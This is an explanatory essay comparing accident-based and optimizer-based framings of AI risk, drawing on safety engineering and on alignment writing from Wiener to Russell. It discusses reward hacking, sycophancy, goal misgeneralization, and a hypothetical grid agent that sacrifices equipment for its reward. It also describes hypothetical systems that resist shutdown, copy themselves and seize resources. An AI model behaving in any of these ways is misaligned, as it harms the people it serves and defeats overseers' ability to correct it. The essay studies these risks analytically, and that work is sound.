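# Accident or optimizer: two framings of AI risk and the research agendas they produce

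## The two framings and the questions that separate them

Researchers tend to describe the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways. In the accident framing, harm from AI is an unintended result of error, poor design or a complicated setting, and engineers can reduce it much as they reduce plane crashes. In the optimizer framing, the main danger is a capable system that pursues a goal different from the one people want. The choice of framing affects which problems researchers work on, what they test for and what lawmakers count as a dangerous event.

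An example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the difference. The paper describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people. In the example, an AI agent runs an electricity grid. One transmission line needs maintenance, but nothing in the agent's data shows this, so the agent overloads the line. The line burns out and causes a power failure, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues class as a mistake.

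In a second version of the story, the operators trained the agent with a reward for power delivered at peak hours, regardless of the state of the equipment afterwards. This agent has the maintenance record. It forecasts that the line will probably burn out, but sends the current through anyway because losing the line tomorrow won't lower tonight's score. Customers lose power just as before, and an engineer who examines the burnt line finds the same damage.

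The two agents need different repairs, though. The agent without the record needs that data, and more testing before anyone connects it to a live grid. The agent with the bad reward already has the record, and better data would only help it judge how heavily it can load each line. Its operators have to change the reward or restrict what the agent may do.

### What a frame does

"Framing" has a fairly exact meaning in the study of political communication. Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the cold war picked out foreign civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for "atheistic aggression" and commended American support for the other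 side.

The two stories about the grid differ on the same elements. Someone who tells the story as an accident sees an outage, attributes it to a gap in the agent's data, and probably judges the operators mildly. The remedy is better engineering. Someone who tells it as a story about an optimizer sees an agent that will sacrifice anything its reward leaves out, and treats the outage as an early warning that did fairly little harm. They blame whoever wrote the reward and then gave the agent control of the grid. Entman notes that a text need not contain all four elements, and plenty of technical writing on AI risk gives a cause and a remedy without a moral judgement.

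What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman found that American news coverage before the 1991 war with Iraq offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and rarely mentioned negotiation. Similarly, an investigator of the outage who asks only which component failed may never read the reward function, while one looking for an unintended goal may overlook a maintenance database that nobody connected.

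The comparison with news coverage is limited because a framing of AI risk is partly a choice of emphasis and partly a factual claim about what goes wrong, which people can check. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22 percent did. Only the wording changed in that experiment, whereas the two stories about the grid differ in their facts. In one, the agent had the record and a reward that did not account for the line, and in the other it lacked the record.

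### The vocabulary

An *objective* is either what people train or tell a system to achieve or what its behaviour tends to bring about. The two can differ, so careful writers say which they mean. A *misspecified objective* is a stated or trained objective that leaves out or distorts something its designers care about, as the peak-hours reward leaves out the line.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training or test measure in a way the designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard illustration, an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. A misspecified objective can also cause harm without reward hacking. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may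 succeed but knock over a vase in its way. The grid agent resembles this second robot because it delivers the power, and the harm comes from effects its reward did not cover.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intend, but usage varies a lot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, applies the word to any propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Shah and colleagues keep it for harm that the system causes "knowingly", in a stretched sense of knowing. The reason for the harmful output has to lie in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put the reason into words. By contrast, if a system tells a normally funny joke about death to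 a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the system about the funeral, they count the joke as a mistake.

"Alignment" is also used more loosely. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", distinguishes three ideals that the term can refer to: systems that do their tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen undesirable trends in society, and systems that do not optimize for undesirable effects in the world, up to and including a takeover. By the first ideal, even the agent without the maintenance record is misaligned, since its output fell short of the most competent output. A listener can therefore infer very little from the word alone about which framing the speaker has in mind.

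*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. *Structural risk* is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, where changing one actor would not prevent it.

*Loss of control* is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its meaning is less settled than its frequent use suggests. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that even writers who discuss the risk at length often never define control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose some control through disruption alone, without an AI system taking charge of anything. A town that cannot keep its lights on has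 lost a little control in this sense, whichever explanation of the grid failure is true. Most discussion of loss of control nonetheless concerns takeover by a capable and misaligned system, which is why the phrase tends to be associated with the optimizer framing.

### Intent and success

Arguments about the framings often conflate two questions: whether any human intended the harm, and whether the system failed at its objective or succeeded at a harmful one. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other, so there are four kinds of case. "Objective" in the table means what people trained or told the system to achieve.

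| | The system failed at its objective | The system succeeded at a harmful objective |
|---|---|---|
| **No human intended the harm** | The grid agent lacks the maintenance record and burns out the line. | The grid agent's reward covers only peak delivery, so the agent sacrifices the line. |
| **A human intended harm** | Criminals release ransomware that throws away the key to their victims' files, so they have no working key to sell. | An AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure, as the hacker asked. |

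Real examples for the top row are easy to find. An AI system once took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Shah and colleagues give this as a present-day example of a mistake. Nobody wanted that answer, and the system gave it because it wasn't capable enough to do better. They class sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as misalignment. In one experiment, users said whether they liked an argument before asking for comments on it, and the model's assessment matched the user's view 80 percent of the time. A likely reason is that the people who rated answers during training gave higher marks to answers they agreed with. If so, the model did well on the measure it was trained on, but the measure was flawed.

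The ransomware in the bottom row is called Sicarii. Ransomware normally encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can sell the key. Computer Weekly reported that Sicarii creates a new pair of keys each time it runs, encrypts the files and then discards the private key, so nothing can unlock them. The security firm Halcyon judged, with moderate confidence, that the developers may have used AI tools to write it and that this could have contributed to the error. The case shows that a malicious tool can fail at its objective and leave its victims worse off, since paying the ransom no longer gets the files back.

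Some cases fit both framings. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent failed at the objective its trainers had in mind, but judged by what its behaviour tends to bring about, it was competent at reaching the wrong place. This is called *goal misgeneralization*: a system learns a goal that fits its training data but turns out to be the wrong one elsewhere. It can accurately be described either as a failure to cope with unfamiliar conditions, using the accident framing, or as competent pursuit of an unwanted goal, using the optimizer framing.

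Some cases are also hard to classify by intent. Suppose a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI system to seize a country but cannot make it obey, and it causes a catastrophe the dictator never wanted. Rob Bensinger raised this case in the discussion below Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a blog post about risks to humanity's survival ("x-risk"). Bensinger would count it as an accident, because the builder's wishes make no difference if the builder is "completely unable to achieve that goal". That seems right for this table too, despite the dictator's bad intentions, as long as the question is whether anyone intended the harm that happened.

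The table also has no good place for structural risk, because it covers one system and one harm at a time. In GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe complained that analysts had sorted risks into deliberate misuse and accidental system failure, which left no category for effects such as AI's influence on the stability of nuclear deterrence. If every utility in a region runs its lines too hot because its competitors do, an investigator can examine each agent and each operator and still miss the reason for the blackout.

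### Two meanings of "accident"

Much of the confusion between the framings comes from the word "accident", which can mean either the whole top row of the table or only its left cell.

The wide meaning of "accident" depends only on human intent. The online essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the usual version, in which accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways and misuse risks come from people who use AI systems maliciously. The grid agent that lacked a record and the one that sacrificed the line both caused accidents in this sense. Amodei and colleagues also use the word widely, and their definition explicitly includes harm from the wrong objective function. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar boundary but call the category "malfunctions", which they list alongside malicious use and systemic risks. Their chapter on malfunctions covers both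 everyday unreliability and loss of control.

The narrow meaning of "accident" depends on competence. Jha and colleagues report that researchers who worry about takeover distinguish the results of optimization from "mere accidents", meaning mistakes and random errors. They call the two sources of danger "harms from misdirected competence" and "harms from incompetence". In its plain form, the accident framing is about incompetence (the left-hand cell), and the optimizer framing is about systems that are competent at the wrong thing (the cell beside it). Proponents of the optimizer framing also argue that competence at a wrong goal grows more dangerous as systems improve, and they have put parts of this argument in mathematical form.

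So two people can agree that the blackout was an accident and still disagree about how to prevent the next one, because one means that the operators did not want it and the other takes "accident" to mean that the agent malfunctioned and needs to work better. The two framings also overlap somewhat, since the accident framing counts poor design among its causes, and a reward that ignores the state of the line is poor design by any ordinary standard.

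The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure may aggravate the other. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucination, in which a language model confidently states falsehoods. Reducing hallucination removes a source of misinformation, but it also makes models more capable, which someone who fears a competent system with a bad goal may not welcome without other safeguards. They propose this trade-off as a question for experiments and have not measured the size of the effect.

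### How researchers combine the framings

Both framings are idealizations, and many researchers use both, sometimes in the same document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one heading for defining a system's purpose and another for assessing whether the system works as specified. The first addresses the agent with the bad reward, and the second addresses the agent that performs badly. A separate heading covers assessing the risk of loss of control.

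Some remedies also serve both framings. To guard against mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend a "shield", a separate system that verifies each action is safe before the AI system carries it out. A shield on the grid, set to the line's true limit, could block the overload whether the agent was ignorant or indifferent. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas can overlap and do not cover every risk, and they expect real incidents to mix them. But they judge that ordinary safety engineering should keep severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan.

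## Accidents: how safety engineering explains unintended harm

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of most of their plan because they trust ordinary safety engineering to deal with them. Safety engineering is older than machine learning and grew out of investigations of reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and hospitals. The investigators did not agree on why accidents happen. The accident framing of AI risk draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, the psychologist James Reason and the engineer Nancy Leveson, who give rather different advice.

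### Perrow: failures that interact

In 1979 more than half the core of a nuclear reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made the situation worse. The whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

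Perrow attributes accidents of this kind to two properties of a system, *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex in this sense. Perrow calls an assembly line "linear" because a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so processes cannot wait, steps have to follow a fixed order, and substitutes are hard to find. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision.

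A dam has the opposite combination. One failure brings on others, but people can understand what failed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow calls the result a *system accident*. He also calls it "normal", though it may be very rare, because no amount of care can rule it out in a system built that way.

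An engineer who accepts this should simplify the interactions and add slack, even if that makes the system less efficient. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. If an accident could kill hundreds of people at once and redesign is not possible, he would sharply scale back the technology or abandon it. He doubts that better management is enough, partly because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling leaves no time for debate, so someone at the top has to give orders, but complexity produces odd combinations of faults that only the people next to the equipment can understand.

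Groups of AI agents may be acquiring both properties. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a classification of risks, describes how one agent's output becomes another's input, so that a single error can grow into a chain of faulty reasoning that human operators struggle to detect and correct. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that connected agents may fail together in ways nobody anticipated. A developer following Perrow's advice would put delays or human checks between the agents and accept the loss of speed.

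### Reason: defences with holes

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, told doctors that their profession still tended to blame the individual who made the last error. He preferred to ask why the defences had failed. Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and written procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, which Reason compared to the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

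Some holes are *active failures*, which are errors and violations by people in direct contact with the system. Their effects are usually brief. Others come from *latent conditions*, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts. Designers or managers introduced these weaknesses earlier, sometimes by many years.

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 fits this description. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) gives eight findings, most of them about a defence that failed. The cement around the well did not keep oil and gas out, and neither did two barriers at the bottom of the casing. The crew then tested the well and accepted the result, although the pressure readings indicated a leak. Signs of inflow appeared in the rig's data about 40 minutes before the crew acted. They then routed the flow into a separator that vented gas onto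 the rig, although they could have sent it overboard. The ventilation system probably carried gas into the engine rooms. The blowout preventer, the equipment meant to close off the well in an emergency, failed to seal it. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days.

Misreading the test was an active failure in Reason's sense. The blowout preventer had latent failures. One of its two control pods had a faulty valve, the other had undercharged batteries, and both faults probably existed before the explosion. BP operated the well, so it was convenient for the company that its investigators found no single action or inaction to blame. But their list of failed defences is specific enough to support the view that several failures combined to cause the accident.

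Reason advises keeping several defences in place, which engineers call *defence in depth*, and looking for latent conditions before they do harm. He compares active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. Draining the swamp works better than swatting mosquitoes one at a time. To find latent conditions, an organization needs staff to report near misses, and they will do so only if they trust it not to punish blameless errors.

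Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply safety science to AI and consider Reason's Swiss cheese model outdated because it assumes that failures are random. This criticism is fair when people multiply the failure rates of several AI safeguards together, because one cause could defeat them all. It is less fair to Reason himself, who wrote that mishaps are "far from being random" and whose latent conditions, such as time pressure, could weaken several layers at once.

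### Leveson: every part works and the plant still fails

A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. Its programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

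Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that no component failed in this accident. The software did what its specification required, and better parts would not have prevented the accident. She therefore distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time under given conditions, and engineers can measure it for a single valve. Whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to, so engineers can determine that only by analyzing the whole plant.

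In Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces a constraint that the whole system needs. At the chemical plant, the missing constraint was that the reactor should never hold catalyst without enough cooling. An engineer who follows the model writes down such constraints, then asks who or what enforces each one and how they would learn that enforcement was weakening. The enforcer may be a valve, a program, a manager or a regulator. Leveson applies the model to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which a rubber seal called an O-ring failed to contain hot gas at ignition. Earlier launches had produced data on eroded seals, and engineers had raised concerns about cold weather, but the people who approved launches did not deal adequately with either.

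*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the hazard analysis that goes with Leveson's model to AI systems that people might lose control of. The analysis identified such hazards in a very simple control system, though no technique can guarantee a complete list. Kroll and colleagues regard good scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as necessary but insufficient. They argue that a score for safety, fairness or alignment describes only one component, the model, and leaves out the people, software and incentives around it.

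### How accidents entered AI research

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied the word "accidents" to AI in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (1984). Minsky expected programmers to stop writing detailed instructions and instead tell computers what they wanted, leaving powerful programs to choose how to do it. He warned that the more choice programs had, the more people would expose themselves to "accidents and incidents" in which they might learn too late that a program had misinterpreted their goals. He compared this to stories of wishes gone wrong, such as *The Monkey's Paw*. Clearer communication would not solve the whole problem, he thought, because people rarely have pure and consistent wishes.

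Minsky thought the gravest risk would come from programs that make themselves more capable. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to "place their goals ahead of ours". The accident is a designer's mistake, but the harm comes from a capable machine with the wrong goal, so the warning fits both framings.

Amodei and colleagues turned accidents into a research programme in 2016. They define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge when designers choose the wrong objective function (the formula that scores how well a system is doing), take too little care over the learning process, or make other implementation errors. They describe five problems, sorted by where the design went wrong, and illustrate each with their example of an office-cleaning robot.

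Two of the problems, negative side effects (such as the toppled vase) and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective function. The robot might hack its reward by blinding itself, or by hiding from people so that they can't tell it about new messes. Amodei and colleagues note that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

In *scalable oversight*, the designers know what they want but cannot practically check the system's behavior often. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers and put aside stray phones. It could ask the office staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object it picks up.

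The remaining two problems arise when the objective is correct but the learning goes wrong. *Safe exploration* concerns harm done while a system is still learning. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *Distributional shift* is a difference between the conditions a system learned in and those it later encounters. Habits that were harmless in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

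This definition included the wrong objective function among the causes of accidents, so it expressed much of the optimizer framing's concern in ordinary machine-learning language. Public discussion of the subject had often involved superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios were unnecessary and likely to encourage imprecise speculation, so they looked for versions of the problem that researchers could experiment on right away.

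Their treatment of side effects is an example. A designer might subtract a penalty *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) from the robot's reward, where *d* measures the distance between the room's current state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes people make. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This works better, but doing nothing can itself be harmful if, for example, the robot is carrying a heavy box.

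Another proposal penalizes the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured as empowerment, which is the most information its possible actions could carry about the future state. This measure is also flawed, because it doesn't capture how large the effects of an action are. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of empowerment, because the robot has only two options, to press it or not.

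Researchers could work on these puzzles without any view about superintelligence, which was a real advantage. But the word "accident" now covered problems that need different fixes, such as those of the two grid agents. Better learning might even make a wrong objective more harmful, since Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way.

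Some later writers define accidents more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classifies a system as misaligned if it works exactly as programmed but pursues the wrong goal. It lists accidents separately as a "risk amplifier", alongside competitive pressure and corporate indifference. The chapter would therefore classify the robot that blinds itself, which the 2016 paper treats as an accident, as a case of misalignment.

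### The organization around the model

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems with real cases. For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, whose developers collect training data on public roads, exposing other people to risk while the systems learn. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her crossing outside a crosswalk. The car had a human operator to catch such errors, but the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did. By Raji and Dobbe's account, US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

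A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 followed a similar pattern. The car's software did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the software at any time, but had come to rely on it and was not ready to act. Investigators named overreliance on automation as a cause and criticized how the car checked that its driver was paying attention. Both cars had a person as a layer of defence, but nobody had made sure that the person could do the job.

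As an example of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The company benefited from the same data use that threatened its customers' privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if the law had protected video records less strongly.

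Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson system. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general to help, and the programme ended without any physician trusting it with actual patients. The system also adapted poorly to new evidence. After regulators approved one cancer drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, experts revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

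Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that AI safety researchers too often focus on what the developer controls, such as the reward function and the training, and overlook the managers, users and bystanders who help determine whether anyone gets hurt. They chose the cases in their short workshop paper to fit the three problems, so the paper cannot show how often organizations are at fault. The car crashes are the best evidence because official investigators also looked beyond the software. The Netflix case is a weaker example of an AI accident because the harm came from a company's decision about data, but it shows that the 2016 definition assumes the designer would have prevented the harm if they had foreseen it.

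Kroll and colleagues find similar organizational failures outside AI. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX. The company argued to regulators that the subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. But the airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed.

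### Does harm fall as systems become more reliable?

The accident framing's main premise is that better engineering can prevent accidents, and the history of engineering supports this up to a point. Perrow himself writes that simple component failures, which people could prevent, cause far more accidents than unforeseen interactions do. He considers even Chernobyl and the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal avoidable, because designers, managers and workers made large mistakes. Leveson's account of steam power is also encouraging. High-pressure boilers often exploded in the first half of the nineteenth century, and added safety devices did not help while engineers misunderstood what went on inside the boilers, but accident rates fell rapidly once they understood it.

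Perrow's reason for doubt is that engineers usually try to gain reliability by adding safeguards, and every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. He argues in *Normal Accidents* that precautions may therefore help create new kinds of accident. Three Mile Island is one example, since a new safety device was among the four things that failed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes another, at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

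Software can have the same problem. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system to protect against software errors. Leveson reports that every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. A shield that checks the grid agent's actions could similarly cause trouble. If it blocks a risky load on one line, the agent might send the current down another line that the shield's designers had not considered.

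After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Perrow argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist", however much effort people put into them. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They accept his criticism of redundancy, but they consider redundancy among the least effective ways to make a system safer. Engineers can instead replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can wire them wrongly. They can equip a ship with lifeboats without predicting why it might sink. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is probably to give it fewer powers, since that removes possible interactions, whereas using a second AI system to watch it adds some.

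This defence of safety engineering does not depend on reliability, and Dulac and colleagues insist that reliable systems can be unsafe. The operators at Three Mile Island reliably followed their training during the accident, and operators elsewhere have prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure. Greater reliability reduces harm when a system fails to meet a sound specification, but it cannot fix a flawed specification.

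Kroll and colleagues describe an AI system with this defect, a US healthcare model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias. A more reliable model with the same objective would have predicted costs more accurately and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

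## Optimizers: the argument that competence at the wrong goal is dangerous

A healthcare model that treats cost as a measure of illness will underestimate some patients' needs however accurately it predicts cost. The optimizer framing makes the stronger claim that some systems do more harm as they get better at their task, because the task is wrong and a more capable system carries it out more thoroughly. Several writers developed this argument between 1960 and 2019, most of them with far more capable machines in mind than any that existed at the time.

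### From Wiener to Russell

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can be original, contrary to popular belief. He cited checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that machines could surpass their designers in some respects, and that the designers might understand a machine's choices only after it had acted on them.

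Wiener gave two examples of what could follow. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, because unsold bottles pile up before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the second, a government uses a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machine has to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

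Wiener advised people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was what they really wanted and not just something that resembled it. Writers often quote this advice without mentioning that he was describing machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in. If the factory owner had counted his bottles every week, he could have stepped in and would have lost very little.

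People are too slow to stop Wiener's machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine could also have a reason to prevent people from trying. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He gave the example of a chess-playing robot in a conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would resist being switched off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources. Nobody gave the robot these aims, but they all help it play more chess.

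Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned against guessing at an AI system's motives by imagining oneself in its place. Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described AI systems as "optimization processes", a class that also includes natural selection, which produces complex organs without having a mind. He wrote that two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody should assume that an AI system will be kind or resentful. He thought few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world, and he worried more about people who were confident but wrong about what the button did.

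The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much wider audience.

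Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, criticized his own field's basic method in *Human Compatible* (2019). Researchers build machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people. If people leave out something they care about, a more capable machine produces a worse result. Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and use people's behavior as evidence. Such a machine would have a reason to let someone switch it off, since the attempt would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.

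### The argument in four steps

The argument that these writers built up has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue objectives effectively.
2. People find it hard to specify an objective that covers everything they care about.
3. Most objectives give a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid correction.
4. So if a system's objective is wrong, greater competence makes it more harmful.

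None of this requires the machine to be conscious or hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a badly specified objective or careless human use could produce catastrophic behaviour without any malevolent intention.

Someone can accept that systems will be effective and objectives hard to specify, but doubt that most objectives favour gaining resources and avoiding correction. That person should expect many failures like the bottle factory, which could do serious damage but which people could usually stop. Loss of control becomes a risk only if the claim about resources and correction is also true.

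### Do capable systems pursue objectives?

Omohundro's case for the first premise comes from economics. Suppose someone would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off. A rival could exploit similar inconsistencies to take the person's money. Omohundro expected that a system able to modify itself would find and remove such inconsistencies. It would end up acting as if it maximized expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

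Bostrom thought this pressure was weaker. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if it meets a clever bookmaker and agrees to bet. If it expects neither, it may have little reason to spend effort making its beliefs consistent.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), which defends the view that advanced AI with the wrong goals could be catastrophic, presents a more serious objection based on how developers train AI systems. Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. The system may end up with a collection of habits, each triggered by certain situations, and no overall goal. Quick human decisions seem to work somewhat like this. A system of competing habits might never pursue anything persistently enough to be dangerous.

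Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that training of this kind can also produce a system that plans. Planning is a flexible way to solve unfamiliar problems, so they expect very capable systems to plan, and a system that plans can work out that resources would be useful. They add that habits could be dangerous too, because training selects them for their usefulness. Many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so safely, even though people are hardly consistent maximizers.

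This reply shows that inconsistency does not guarantee safety, but it also makes the prediction less definite. A consistent maximizer would look for resources whenever they helped, while a system of mixed habits might do so only in some situations, and the argument gives no way to tell how often. The theory also does not determine how consistently models err, though researchers have begun to measure this in present models.

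### Could a capable system work out what people meant?

Objectives are hard to specify, starting with small choices of wording. Omohundro's chess robot contains a register that counts its wins. If the programmer tells the robot to maximize the number in the register, the robot can increase it without playing chess. Omohundro recommended stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This prevents that shortcut, but a goal about the world can still omit something important, as the grid agent's reward omitted the condition of the line.

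Economists have studied a similar problem among people. A "principal", such as an employer, designs incentives for an "agent", such as an employee, whose actions it cannot fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares this with writing a reward function, because in both cases the agent can pursue a measurable stand-in at the expense of what the principal wanted.

One objection is that a clever machine might work out what people meant. A system able to run a factory could surely grasp that the owner didn't want to go bankrupt. This objection is stronger now than it was in 1960 or 2012, because language models usually interpret loosely worded requests sensibly.

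The standard reply is that a machine can understand a wish without being moved by it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and an agent can apply that skill to any end. He cites David Hume's view that action requires a desire as well as beliefs, although he does not think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume being right. He also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might know exactly what its makers had hoped for and keep calculating.

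The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally practical to build. He thought a goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values, but he wrote that before developers trained systems on enormous amounts of human writing. The thesis therefore rules out the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but leaves open how often a particular kind of training will produce bad ones.

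A good grasp of language also does not remove the specification problem, because developers still have to choose what training rewards. If training rewards flattery, a model that understands people better could flatter them more skilfully.

### Why would a system gain resources or avoid correction?

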